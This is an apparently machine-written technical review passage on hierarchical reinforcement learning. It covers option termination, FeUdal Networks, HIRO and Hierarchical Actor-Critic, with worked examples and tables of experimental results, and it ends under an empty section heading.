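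They tested this in four rooms with a goal that moved every 20 episodes. Only the manager's value estimates depended on the goal's location. The options ended in compact regions, and the agent learned better than an option-critic with a deliberation cost. In a separate planning test, sets of options with more predictable endings generally led to good plans sooner. Predictable endings help a manager because it can estimate where it will next take control.

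But here the designer has chosen predictability as the goal in advance. Any single end state satisfies the objective equally well, and in a small test the method tended to settle on the most visited one, which need not be useful for the task. An option that never ends is also a trivial solution to the formula. Harutyunyan and colleagues did not see this happen, but they left open how to rule it out in general.

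Two options with predictable endings can still end in the same doorway, so other methods reward diversity. *Learning Diverse Options via InfoMax Termination Critic* (2020) trains endings so that the start and end states reveal which option ran. Klissarov and colleagues describe related methods that train the options' policies. In one, DIAYN, a classifier guesses from the current state which option is running. The option's reward is the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct option, minus the logarithm of that option's prior probability. With four equally likely options, the reward is ln(0.9/0.25), or about 1.28, when the classifier gives the correct option a probability of 0.9, and zero when it does no better than chance.

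Diversity terms therefore reward goal dependence even when the differences between options don't help with the task. Most methods in this family also run each option for a fixed number of steps set by the designer.

### Do learned endings contribute anything?

*When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) compares the original option-critic with a control in which every option ends at every step. If options help because they run for several steps, the control should do much worse.

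They first analysed the rule that the termination update moves towards, under which an option continues only if it is strictly better than a fresh choice. If the manager always picks the option with the highest value, and the termination rule uses the same values, the running option can at best tie with a fresh choice. The rule therefore ends the option at every step and behaves exactly like the control. The manager may still pick the same option ten times in a row, so behaviour can look extended even though the learned ending does not affect it.

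The outcome changes if the manager explores by adding a bonus to rarely tried options while the termination rule uses the plain averages. Liu and Jing give an example with a good option, whose reward is 1 three quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and a bad option, whose reward is always 0.5. The agent starts by trying each option's two actions once. With probability 1/16, both tries of the good option yield 0, so its average is 0 against 0.5 for the bad one. The bonus later makes the manager favor the good option, but the termination rule never ends the bad one, so the agent never gets the data that would correct its estimate.

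Regret is the expected reward lost compared with always making the best choice. Over T steps, the learned rule's regret in this example is at least (T − 2)/64, while the control's is at most 64 ln T plus about 2. After a million steps, the learned rule's regret is at least 15,600 and the control's is at most 887. Liu and Jing also give a reverse example, in which the agent is already running the best option and the termination rule prevents pointless exploration. Their theorems rule out a general guarantee for this kind of ending, but don't show that it always does harm.

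A third result is that the control, an agent that reselects its option at every step, is equivalent to a flat agent whose actions are pairs of an option and an action. The flat agent's performance guarantees can therefore apply to the control too.

The main experiments used the four-rooms grid with five kinds of movement, ranging from no disturbance to frequent random jumps, and 350 training runs per setting. With a reward only at the goal, learned endings reduced steps by 12 to 24 per cent when the agent had two options. With four options the difference was at most 5 per cent either way, and with eight the learned endings were 11 to 37 per cent worse. In neural-network versions with continuous movement, learned endings neither consistently helped nor consistently hurt, and most error ranges were wide.

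Liu and Jing also evaluated frozen agents exactly, in a version with a penalty of 1 for every step. Going from one option to eight cut the average path from 962 steps to 117 with learned endings, and from 963 to 122 with the control. Options in the control last only one step, so longer-running options can't explain the improvement.

### Why more options seemed to help

Liu and Jing trace the improvement to a fault inside the options. The original four-rooms settings multiply each action's estimated advantage by 250 before it affects the option's preferences. With four equally likely actions, an advantage of only 0.008 makes the sampled action about 71 per cent likely after one update, and an advantage of 0.032 makes it more than 99.9 per cent likely. The option then rarely tries another action in that state, and its policy there stops learning.

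They call this "policy necrosis". A state is necrotic for an option if the option has settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there. In the version with the most frequent jumps, about 59 per cent of states were necrotic for a typical option, regardless of how many options the agent had. But the share of states that were necrotic for every option fell from 59 per cent with one option to 36.5 with two, 15.5 with four and 3.9 with eight. The average path shortened from 960 steps to 221.

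Adding options therefore helped by making the manager less likely to reach a state where all of them failed, not by improving any individual option. If the failures had been independent, all eight options would have failed in only about 1.5 per cent of states. By Liu and Jing's formula, the eight options were equivalent to about 6.2 independent ones in this test and 4.1 with a reward only at the goal. Their rule of thumb that a set of options is equivalent to about half as many independent ones fits the second figure much better.

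With eight options, the manager's choices had a real effect on the agent's behaviour, but they were often poor. In 42.7 per cent of states, it picked a necrotic option even though a sound one was available.

To test the diagnosis, Liu and Jing made the options take a random action 10 per cent of the time during training. When the only reward was at the goal, the random actions began halfway through training. When every step was penalised, they began at the start, and all agents reselected their option at every step. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal in tests without random actions.

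| Options | Goal reward, no added exploration | Goal reward, added exploration | Step cost, no added exploration | Step cost, added exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 306.7 | 55.4 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 152.9 | 67.2 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 79.1 | 69.3 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 56.4 | 60.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Depending on the reward, a single option with enough exploration did about as well as eight options without it, or much better. Once exploration had fixed the underlying problem, adding options generally made the agent learn more slowly, because the same amount of training had to cover more policies and the manager had more policies to distinguish.

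This is strong evidence about the original four-rooms result but weaker evidence about large tasks. The test for necrosis requires knowing the optimal actions, which is feasible in a grid of 104 cells. Bacon and colleagues had also noticed in their Atari work that option policies quickly stopped varying, and added a penalty to discourage this, so the fault may explain less there. The neural-network tests do suggest that the fault isn't confined to the grid's extreme settings. One option without extra exploration took about 970 of a maximum 1,000 steps, and a bonus for varied actions reduced this to 207 in one environment and 156 in the other.

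Liu and Jing describe deliberation costs and predictable endings as stopgaps. But their theorems cover only endings trained on the return and leave open whether endings trained on a different objective can help.

### Options with subgoals of their own

Klissarov and colleagues report better evidence for options that each have a subgoal. One such method, skill chaining, works backwards from the task's goal. The agent first learns an option that reaches the goal and the set of states from which that option usually succeeds. That set becomes the subgoal of the next option, and the agent repeats this until the chain reaches its starting point.

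The start set matters here, whereas in the option-critic every option can start in any state. For each state, the agent estimates the probability that an option will reach its subgoal from there. After each step, it moves the previous state's estimate towards 1 if the new state satisfies the subgoal, and otherwise towards the new state's estimate.

The manager multiplies its preferences by these forecasts, with an allowance for uncertainty. Suppose it prefers one option to another by 0.7 to 0.3, but their chances of success are 0.1 and 0.9. Without the allowance, the products are 0.07 and 0.27, so it picks the second option 79 per cent of the time. The worker's known abilities therefore limit which options the manager picks.

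According to Klissarov and colleagues, skill chaining has needed less experience than non-hierarchical methods to learn goal-reaching tasks. They give two reasons. The manager's update covers a whole option, so information about the reward travels back faster. Each option also brings the agent closer to the goal, where the values are more informative. The first reason would apply to any option that lasts several steps, but the second requires the option to end closer to the goal.

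This doesn't contradict Liu and Jing, who studied options without subgoals. It also doesn't show how much the subgoals contribute, because the comparison is with flat agents, not the option-critic. Skill chaining can't build its first option until exploration or a demonstration has reached the goal. Its subgoals must be conditions that a state either meets or doesn't, which excludes tasks such as running as fast as possible. Klissarov and colleagues warn that discovering a hierarchy can take more experience and computation than solving the task without one, though an agent may make up the difference if it can reuse its options across many tasks.

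## FeUdal Networks: a manager that sets directions and a worker that also sees the task reward

Unlike the option-critic, FeUdal Networks (FuN) gives its worker explicit subgoals. Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues at DeepMind presented it in 2017 in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. The system plays video games from the screen image. Its manager has to learn its own commands, whereas a designer wrote the ones in Dayan and Hinton's maze, such as "South" and "East". FuN's worker also receives the task reward, which the workers in the maze did not.

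### From the screen to an action

At every step, FuN goes through the following stages:

1. A neural network for images turns the screen into 256 numbers, which the manager and the worker share.
2. The manager passes these numbers through another layer to get its latent state s, a learned summary of the situation. Its subgoals are directions in the space of these summaries, not directions on the screen.
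3. The manager's recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, outputs a vector. The program scales this vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters. This is the subgoal g.
4. The program adds up the last c subgoals, with c = 10. A learned linear projection φ turns the sum into a shorter vector w of 16 numbers.
5. The worker's own recurrent network outputs a table U with a row of 16 numbers for each action. This network does not receive the subgoal.
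6. Each action's score is the sum of the products of its row with w. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, which are higher for higher scores.

For example, if w had two numbers instead of 16, it could be (1, 0.5). Suppose the rows of U are (−1, 0) for "left", (1, 0) for "right" and (0, 1) for "fire". The scores are then −1, 1 and 0.5, so the worker chooses left 8 per cent of the time, right 57 per cent and fire 35 per cent. Reversing the subgoals flips the sign of w and of every score, which changes the probabilities to 74, 10 and 16 per cent.

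FuN's manager sets a new subgoal at every step. It is still slow in the sense that its instructions to the worker change gradually, because each subgoal concerns the next ten steps and stays in the sum of recent subgoals for about that long. The manager's memory, which Vezhnevets and colleagues call a dilated LSTM, also has ten parts that take turns to update. Ten steps cover 40 frames of the game because the agent repeats each action for four frames.

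### How the manager learns where to point

The manager changes its parameters in proportion to

A × ∇ cos(sₜ₊c − sₜ, gₜ)

Here A is the manager's advantage, the task return that followed minus the return the manager had predicted. The gradient, ∇, is the direction of change in the parameters that raises the cosine fastest. The cosine compares the direction the latent state moved with the subgoal. It is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

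Suppose the subgoal is (1, 0) and the latent state moves by (3, 4) over the next ten steps. The cosine between them is 0.6. If the return was better than predicted, the update turns the subgoal towards (0.6, 0.8), the direction in which the state moved, and if it was worse, away from that direction.

The update therefore uses the direction the worker took, whether or not the worker was following the subgoal. Dayan and Hinton's managers discarded experience from disobedient workers, but FuN's manager learns from it, which makes its subgoals harder to interpret. If a worker ignored every subgoal but played well, the manager would gradually learn to set subgoals in the directions the worker was already going. The subgoals would then closely match the worker's movements without influencing them.

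Vezhnevets and colleagues derive the update by assuming that the worker's movements follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution, a bell-shaped distribution over directions, centered on the subgoal. They make the likelihood of a direction proportional to e raised to the cosine of the angle between that direction and the subgoal. A movement along the subgoal is then e², or about 7.4, times as likely as one in the opposite direction. The logarithm of this likelihood is the cosine plus a constant, so the update is the same as an ordinary policy gradient for choosing where to end up. The derivation depends on the assumption that the worker tends to follow subgoals.

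The subgoal reward encourages the worker to make that assumption true:

rₜ = (1/c) × the sum of cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ) for i = 1 to c

At each step, the program computes the cosine between each of the last ten subgoals and the movement since the manager set that subgoal. The worker's intrinsic reward is the average of the ten cosines. If five of them are 0.8 and five are 0.2, the reward is 0.5.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because they expected a worker to move in a given direction more reliably than it could reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in many places, such as "swim up for air" in a submarine game. However, the cosine reward ignores distance. The reward in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022) partly addresses this by also comparing the vectors' lengths.

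### Why the worker's gradients stop at the subgoal

Every part of FuN is differentiable, so Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the whole network on the worker's actions, with gradients flowing back through φ into the manager. They blocked these gradients because training the manager this way would deprive the subgoals of "any semantic meaning". It would adjust g in whatever way improved the worker's next actions, so a vector meant as a direction might become a code for "press fire", and the manager would be an ordinary hidden layer. Instead, the manager learns only from the task return and the direction travelled. The worker's gradients still train φ, so the worker learns its own interpretation of the subgoals.

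The manager's update also treats the latent states as fixed. Otherwise, training could increase the cosine by changing the latent space so that past movements line up with the subgoals.

Subgoals can keep their meaning even when some gradients flow from the worker to the manager. In *Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019), the manager maximizes the task return plus λ times the worker's subgoal return, and the gradient of the second term flows from the worker to the manager. The subgoals keep their meaning because a fixed formula still compares each one with what the worker does.

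In one task, a simulated four-legged robot collects apples and avoids bombs. The system's best score was 4.10 with λ = 0.01, compared with 3.04 with λ = 0. In a traffic-control task, λ = 0.02 raised the best score from 3,852 to 4,546. The workers' subgoal returns also rose, but larger values of λ slowed or stopped training. Higher subgoal returns don't necessarily mean that the worker followed its subgoals more closely, because a manager that benefits from those returns can also raise them by setting easier subgoals.

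### Does the missing bias guarantee control?

A projection often adds a constant, called a bias, whatever its input. With a bias, training could reduce φ's other weights to zero and leave a fixed w, and the worker could then play well without using the subgoals. FuN's projection has no bias. Vezhnevets and colleagues say that φ therefore "can never produce a constant non-zero vector", and that this ensures the subgoal always influences the policy. If the weights were all zero, w would be zero too, and the worker would choose its actions completely at random.

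This argument covers all possible subgoals, but a manager may use only some of them. Suppose its only subgoals are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), which point 74 degrees apart. A projection with no bias that uses only the first number outputs 0.8 for both, so w is constant and the worker behaves identically under either subgoal. A larger network can come close to this if the manager's subgoals all share a large component.

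Even when different subgoals produce different action scores, the effect on behaviour may be small. If two actions score 5 and 3, the worker picks the first 88 per cent of the time. If another subgoal changes the scores to 4 and 3, the worker still picks the first action 73 per cent of the time.

The manager's goal can also influence the worker in the wrong direction, as with the worker in the first section that walked north when told to go east. The missing bias does not prevent this. Only the subgoal reward favours going east, so whether the worker follows the goal depends on how much weight that reward has.

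### When it pays to disregard the subgoal

FuN's worker maximizes

task return + α × subgoal return

where the designer chooses α. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a softer approach than Dayan and Hinton's strict reward hiding, which Ahilan and Dayan largely kept in 2019.

Suppose the worker can spend ten steps following its subgoal, with an average subgoal reward of 0.6 per step, or 6 in total. Or it can turn aside to collect an item worth 1 in task reward, with an average subgoal reward of 0.1, or 1 in total. Leaving out discounting, the worker's totals are:

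| α | Follow the subgoal | Turn aside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

The break-even α is the task reward gained by turning aside divided by the subgoal reward lost, which is 1/5 here. With two items within reach it would be 2/5, so a worker with the same α can follow its subgoal in one game but turn aside in another. At α = 0, the worker is in the same position as Jameson's second cart controller, which learned to treat the manager's plans as disturbances.

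The worker's discount partly limits the conflict. In most of the Atari tests it was 0.95 per step, so a task reward 100 steps away kept only 0.6 per cent of its weight. Distant rewards could therefore affect the worker mainly through the manager's subgoals, but nearby rewards could still lead it away from those subgoals.

The worker may be right to turn aside, since the manager may have overlooked the item. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Dilokthanakul, Pawlowski and colleagues, 2017) defends a mixed reward for this reason. Every 100 steps, the manager chooses a part of the screen or a feature the network has learned, and the worker earns subgoal reward for making it change. The worker's total reward is β times the task reward plus 1 − β times the subgoal reward.

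In one sequence from Montezuma's Revenge, a game of traps and locked doors, the manager chose a patch of the screen covering a ladder, and the worker went there. The manager then chose a different patch, but the worker ignored it and fetched a key, which earned task reward. Dilokthanakul and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent does not depend entirely on the manager. Of the five values of β they tried, 0.75 worked best in all four games. With no task reward, the worker did very poorly, and with no subgoal reward, it did about as well as a non-hierarchical agent.

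In a later update, FeUdal Networks reports that a flat agent trained on the same kind of mixed reward did as well in Montezuma's Revenge, and concludes that the manager's decisions had not contributed significantly to the result. The extra reward had helped the network learn useful features. A good score from a worker with a mixed reward is therefore weak evidence that the manager controls the worker.

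### Montezuma's Revenge and other games

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with a non-hierarchical agent that had an ordinary recurrent memory and about as many parameters. They trained each method 100 times with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the five best runs, so the curves show performance with good settings rather than typical performance.

In Montezuma's Revenge, taking the key and opening a door in the first room is worth 400 points. The baseline needed more than 300 million training steps to reach that score and stayed there until about 900 million. FuN solved the first room in under 200 million steps and went on to several others, scoring up to 2,600 points. Some of this advantage may have come simply from giving more weight to distant rewards, because FuN's manager had a discount of 0.999 and the baseline had 0.99. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by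 Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* later reported more than 35,000 points without using human knowledge of the game.

The results on ten other Atari games were mixed:

| Result | Games |
|---|---|
| FuN better | Ms. Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar, Enduro, Frostbite |
| About equal | Hero, Space Invaders |
| Baseline better | Seaquest, Breakout, Alien |

In Frostbite, the best FuN agent scored about seven times as much as the others. In Enduro, a racing game with a long wait for the first reward, every baseline agent failed. A baseline with the shorter-horizon discount of 0.95 did best in Seaquest and Breakout, which suggests that long-term planning mattered little there. FuN learned faster and scored higher than the baseline in four 3D tasks that required memory.

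FuN far outscored the option-critic on some games, with more than 20 times its score on Asterix and more than three times on Zaxxon. But FuN used a stronger underlying learning method, so these gaps don't measure the benefit of explicit subgoals.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also examined what the subgoals meant in the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. For each step, they found the later state whose direction from the current one best matched the subgoal. The same few states recurred, including ones near the ladder and the key, where earlier researchers had placed subgoals by hand. This shows that the manager had picked out meaningful places, but not that its subgoals sent the worker there. Some later state always matches best, even if the match is poor, and the manager's update would also make it point towards the key if the worker regularly fetched the key on its own.

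### Holding a subgoal fixed

A test in Seaquest gives better evidence of control, because the experimenters set the subgoals themselves. They recorded the manager's subgoals during play, gave the worker one of them as a constant input for a whole episode, and mapped where its submarine spent its time. Different subgoals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it swim up for oxygen. In a 3D water maze, they held random subgoals fixed for 200 steps and plotted the different paths the agent took from the starting point.

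These tests support the claim that the worker's behaviour depends on its subgoals, but they may exaggerate how strongly it does so in normal play. Ten copies of the same unit-length subgoal add up to a vector of length 10, while ten subgoals in unrelated directions add up to a length of about √10, or 3.2. The action scores are proportional to this sum, so a constant subgoal can affect them about three times as strongly as unrelated ones. Subgoals in real play probably fall between these extremes. The evidence is also visual, and the paper doesn't quantify how much the worker's behaviour changed.

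Vezhnevets and colleagues did not report how often the worker reached its subgoals or the average cosine between subgoals and movements, although the training program computes these cosines to reward the worker. A high average could mean either that the worker follows the manager or that the manager chooses subgoals that match what the worker would do anyway. Substituting other subgoals would distinguish these explanations, because the cosine would stay high only if the worker followed the new ones. Vezhnevets and colleagues also did not compare the worker's action probabilities under two subgoals in the same state, or check whether the agent earned more task reward when it followed its subgoals.

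Later work measures goal dependence directly. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, use two measures:

- **Action-goal mutual information** is how much knowing the goal helps to predict the action when the state is already known. If two goals are equally likely in a state and always lead to different actions, it is one bit. If they lead to the same action, it is zero.
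- **The goal Jacobian** describes how much the action changes in response to a small change in the goal. It is easier to compute for a neural network, but it covers only small changes.

In FuN, the action scores are a linear function of the summed subgoals, so multiplying U by φ's matrix would give the scores' sensitivity to that sum in any state.

Zhou and colleagues trained policies on recorded behaviour, using states from later in each recording as goals. In testing, a perfect planner supplied nearby subgoals, always the same number of steps ahead. Policies trained to imitate the recordings were much worse at reaching these subgoals when their training also included more distant goals. The decline was generally smaller for policies trained with reinforcement learning. In both groups, training on distant goals made actions depend less on the goal and more on the current state.

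A distant goal often reveals little about the next action. If a robot has to move three objects, for example, up to six orders lead to the same final arrangement. Training long-range policies to copy the sensitivities of policies trained only on nearby goals improved performance, which suggests that low goal sensitivity was a cause of the failures and not just a side effect.

### What the ablations isolate

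An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much it matters. Vezhnevets and colleagues tested several variants of FuN on Atari games:

- **Subgoals trained by the worker's gradients.** This version had the same network but no subgoal reward, much like the option-critic. It did significantly worse than the full system.
- **Subgoals trained by an ordinary policy gradient.** The manager treated the subgoal as an action and did not use the direction travelled. This also did significantly worse.
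- **Absolute subgoals.** The manager specified points in the latent space instead of directions, again with significantly worse results.
- **Subgoal reward alone.** The worker received no task reward, as in Dayan and Hinton's maze. This did better than the three variants above but worse than the full system.
- **A horizon of c = 1.** This hurt performance, but less than the other changes did.

The first and fourth variants are the most informative about control. A worker rewarded only for following directions did better than one that shared its whole training signal with the manager, so the subgoal reward helped. Adding the task reward improved the score further, but the test doesn't show whether the worker used it to carry out subgoals more skilfully or to override bad ones.

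The result for c = 1 suggests that FuN's success depended less on a long horizon than on a separately trained manager. But FuN failed badly when an ordinary memory replaced the manager's slow one.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also varied α from 0 to 1 while keeping the other settings fixed. Higher values clearly went with higher scores in Gravitar and Amidar, but in other games the best value could be below 1. They measured only the game score, so the sweep can't be used to tell at what α the worker starts to ignore its subgoals. *HERAKLES* (2025), which uses FuN as a baseline, sets α to 0.5 and keeps the horizon of 10.

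Vezhnevets and colleagues also took agents trained with each action repeated four times, made the manager's horizon and memory four times longer, and retrained the agents without repeats. These agents did better than both agents trained from scratch and baseline agents transferred in the same way. The researchers see this as a step towards moving a manager from one robot body to another. But they transferred the worker along with the manager, so it is unclear how much the manager contributed to the improvement.

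FuN's design did not carry over well to simulated robots. Nachum and colleagues added three of its components to their own 2018 system, first separately and then together. The table shows the average results of the best policies found in ten million steps. The Ant Gather column shows a score for collecting apples and avoiding bombs, and the other columns show success rates.

| System | Ant Gather | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
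|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own system | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| With FuN's manager update | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| With FuN's cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| With subgoals in a learned space | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With all three | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The learned goal space hurt performance the most. Nachum and colleagues suggest that the worker lacks a useful signal early in training because the learned space is not yet meaningful. Their experiments only partly test FuN, because they had no access to its official code and left out its special memory, which they considered unnecessary for these tasks. A robot's state also includes its position, so a designer starts with good coordinates that a video game screen doesn't provide.

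### Other ways to combine the rewards

Klissarov and colleagues note that nobody has thoroughly examined how best to combine task and subgoal rewards. They describe one approach that treats the balance as a constrained optimization problem. The program adjusts the weight between two objectives during training, so the designer doesn't have to fix it in advance.

Murphy (2026), in *A note on goal-based hierarchical RL*, proposes a reward without a fixed weight like α. The worker decides when its goal is finished and receives the ordinary task reward until then. When it declares the goal finished, a learned model estimates the probability σ that this is true, and the reward becomes

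σ × task reward + (1 − σ) × penalty

If the task reward is 0, the penalty is −1 and σ is 0.2, the worker receives a reward of −0.8. This reward trains the estimates of how well the worker can achieve each goal. The policies train on the task reward alone, unless the designer uses the penalized reward for them too.

The penalty discourages false claims of success, but it doesn't directly reward progress towards the goal. A worker could avoid the penalty by never declaring a goal finished and just collecting task reward. Murphy therefore suggests adding a term to control how long each goal lasts, such as a deliberation cost or a prior over durations.

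## HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic: managers that set states to reach

FuN's subgoals were directions in a learned space, which made it hard to tell whether the worker had carried one out. HIRO (Nachum et al., 2018) uses states as subgoals instead. In tests on a simulated four-legged robot, the manager sets a subgoal by specifying a change in the robot's position and joint angles, so we can measure how far from it the worker ends up.

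### A target that stays put

Every c steps, HIRO's manager outputs a desired change g, which makes the target state s + g. In between, the robot moves and the change still needed shrinks, so a fixed rule updates the subgoal at each step:

gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁

Suppose the robot stands at 2 metres and the subgoal is +6, so the target is 8. If the robot moves to 3, the subgoal becomes +5 and the target is still 8.

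The worker's reward for that step is minus the remaining distance, or −5. As in Dayan and Hinton's maze, the worker receives no task reward. But in HIRO its reward rises as it gets closer to the goal, even if it never arrives, and it gets no extra reward for arriving.

### Relabelling old experience

HIRO trains both layers on stored experience so that it needs far fewer new trials. But the manager's stored experience goes out of date as the worker improves. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) compares this to two people trying to work together while the meanings of their words keep changing.

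HIRO's remedy is relabelling. It replaces the subgoal in an old record with one that would make the current worker act as the old worker did, and leaves the rewards and the landing state alone. The program tries ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change that actually took place, and eight random draws from a bell curve centred on that change. It gives each candidate g̃ the score

−½ × the sum of ‖aᵢ − π(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² over the c steps

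Here aᵢ is the old worker's action, and π(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is the action the current worker would take in the same state, given the candidate subgoal updated to step i by the rule above. The score measures how likely the old actions would be under the current worker, and the candidate with the highest score is chosen.

As an example, take a robot on a line whose action is the distance it moves in one step, with c = 3. Early in training, the manager asked for +8 from position 0, and the worker moved one metre per step and landed at 3. The current worker covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step. Three of the ten candidates might look like this:

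| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's actions at positions 0, 1 and 2 | Score | Where the current worker would land from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the original) | 2, 1.75, 1.5 | −0.91 | 4.6 |
| 3 (the actual change) | 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 | −0.44 | 1.7 |
| 5 (a random draw) | 1.25, 1, 0.75 | −0.06 | 2.9 |

HIRO would store a goal of 5. The manager would learn from the corrected record that a goal of 5 takes the robot to 3, which is nearly true of the current worker. It would have learned from the original record that a goal of 8 leads to 3, when it now leads to 4.6. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sketches a simpler version that always stores the actual change as the goal. With that version, the manager would learn that a goal of 3 leads to 3, although the current worker would only get to 1.7.

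As a side effect, the manager in this example learns to set a subgoal of 5 to get the robot to 3. The worker doesn't reach 5 in the time it has, but the subgoal produces the right movement. HIRO's score doesn't favour subgoals that the worker reaches.

### Hierarchical Actor-Critic: records of a perfect worker

At about the same time, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed a different method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*. HAC can have more than two levels. Each level receives a goal state from above and gives the level below a subgoal state. The lower level has at most H attempts to reach it and returns control early if it succeeds. Every level receives a reward of −1 per decision until it reaches its own goal, when it receives 0.

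HAC rewrites its records in two ways. Levy and colleagues explain both using a robot that has to reach a flag, with H = 5. The manager sets a subgoal, and after five steps the robot has stopped short of it. HAC then stores a hindsight action, a record in which the place where the robot stopped replaces the original subgoal, so the subgoal counts as reached. The reward is −1 because the robot hasn't reached the flag.

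HAC creates a hindsight goal by copying the records of a run and replacing the flag in all of them with a place the robot did reach, such as its final position. The last record in the copy then has a reward of 0, so even a failed run supplies an example of success. HAC does the same with the worker's records.

Hindsight actions train the manager as if its worker were already perfect. For the robot on a line, HAC would store 3 and rely on the worker to learn to get there, whereas HIRO stores whatever goal suits the current worker. Levy and colleagues argue that HIRO's manager may be unable to learn a useful policy until the worker settles.

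HAC clearly beat HIRO on all three tasks used to compare them, which involved a pendulum, a robot arm and a four-legged robot. But HIRO doesn't use hindsight goals, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of relabelling is better for the manager. Kreidieh and colleagues later found that their version of HAC could not learn to make a two-legged robot dribble a football, a task on which HIRO made slow progress.

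Gürtler and colleagues proved that hindsight actions give the manager consistent records, in which the same choice in the same state always has the same distribution of results. The proof requires subgoals that specify the entire state. If they specify only the robot's position, the proof fails whenever something else is moving. Suppose the robot has to step onto a moving platform. Early in training the worker takes eight seconds to reach the edge, and later it takes four. In both cases the manager's record is correct that it chose the edge as the subgoal and the robot got there, but the platform is in a different place. Gürtler and colleagues therefore have the manager specify the arrival time as well, which makes the records consistent again as long as the robot doesn't influence the moving object between one subgoal and the next.

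### Testing whether the worker can reach a subgoal

Hindsight actions only describe states that the worker reached within H steps. They give the manager no data on more distant subgoals, so its network may assign those subgoals high Q-values by accident.

HAC fills the gap with subgoal testing. About 30 per cent of the time, the lower levels pursue a subgoal without their usual exploration noise. If they miss it, the manager gets an extra training record with the original subgoal, a reward of −H and no credit for later rewards. With H = 10, the reward is −10, the lowest Q-value the program allows.

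The effect of testing depends on whether a worker can reach the subgoal in H steps. If no worker could, all the subgoal's records are penalties and its Q-value falls towards −10. If the current worker can, testing changes almost nothing. If only a better worker could, the Q-value is an average of the penalties and the values from hindsight records. For example, if the hindsight records give −3 and one relevant record in five is a penalty, the estimate settles at 0.8 × −3 + 0.2 × −10 = −4.4. The manager then favours subgoals the worker can reach now, but can still choose ones the worker may soon learn to reach.

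Levy and colleagues tested two alternatives with three-level agents. Without subgoal testing, the managers always learned to set subgoals that the level below could not reach in H steps. The lower levels then had to attempt long sequences of actions they had not been trained for. These subgoals had high Q-values, probably because the training records never included a penalty for them.

In the other alternative, the manager received the penalty for every miss, even if exploration noise had caused it. These agents also did significantly worse than the standard version. Levy and colleagues think the managers learned to set subgoals too close by, because noise is less likely to spoil them. Reaching the goal then takes a longer sequence of subgoals, which takes longer to learn. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the first one, because they report success curves but not subgoal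 distances.

### Subgoals that work although the worker misses them

In all these systems, the worker learns to reach the manager's subgoals while the manager learns to set ones within the worker's ability. Neither process guarantees that the subgoals stay meaningful. The manager might learn to set subgoals that are easy but useless, or impossible ones that happen to push the worker in the right direction.

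Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues (2022), in *State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation*, measured how far the worker ended up from its subgoals in HIRO, HRAC and their own method, SAGA. HRAC, a 2020 method by Tianren Zhang and colleagues, adds an adjacency constraint, which confines the manager to subgoals that a learned network classifies as reachable before the manager's next decision. SAGA builds on HRAC by training another network to tell the manager's new subgoals from relabelled ones, and training the manager to make them hard to tell apart. The table shows averages over ten runs of five million steps.

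| Task | HIRO: distance | HIRO: success | HRAC: distance | HRAC: success | SAGA: distance | SAGA: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Maze | 10.74 | 0.54 | 3.41 | 0.83 | 2.79 | 0.93 |
| Ant Maze, reward only at the target | 14.14 | 0.29 | 4.38 | 0.75 | 2.13 | 0.92 |
| Ant Push | 9.38 | 0.00 | 4.95 | 0.06 | 2.62 | 0.72 |
| Ant Fall | 11.40 | 0.01 | 4.10 | 0.11 | 2.49 | 0.47 |

HIRO solved the first maze more than half the time even though its workers stopped nearly 11 units from their subgoals on average, so an agent can succeed with subgoals it generally does not reach. *Bidirectional-Reachable Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Mutually Responsive Policies* (Luo, Ji and colleagues, 2024) plots HIRO's subgoals and reports a similar pattern, in which the manager places them far ahead of the worker to draw it forward.

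It is somewhat unclear how much the distant subgoals contributed, because the averages don't separate successful episodes from failed ones and nobody gave the worker a different subgoal to see whether it would go elsewhere. The 14.14 in the second maze didn't vary between runs and equals the diagonal of a 10-by-10 square, so the managers may have been stuck at the edge of their permitted range.

HIRO's success rates also depend heavily on the implementation and the training time. Nachum and colleagues reported a rate of 0.99 in their own version of Ant Maze, with twice as many training steps.

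Closer subgoals mostly went with more success, except in Ant Push, where HRAC roughly halved HIRO's subgoal distance but still succeeded only 6 per cent of the time. The robot has to walk round a movable block and push it aside. HRAC's constraint made subgoals easier to reach, but they often led straight towards the target, which pushes the block into the way.

### Making the manager pay for misses

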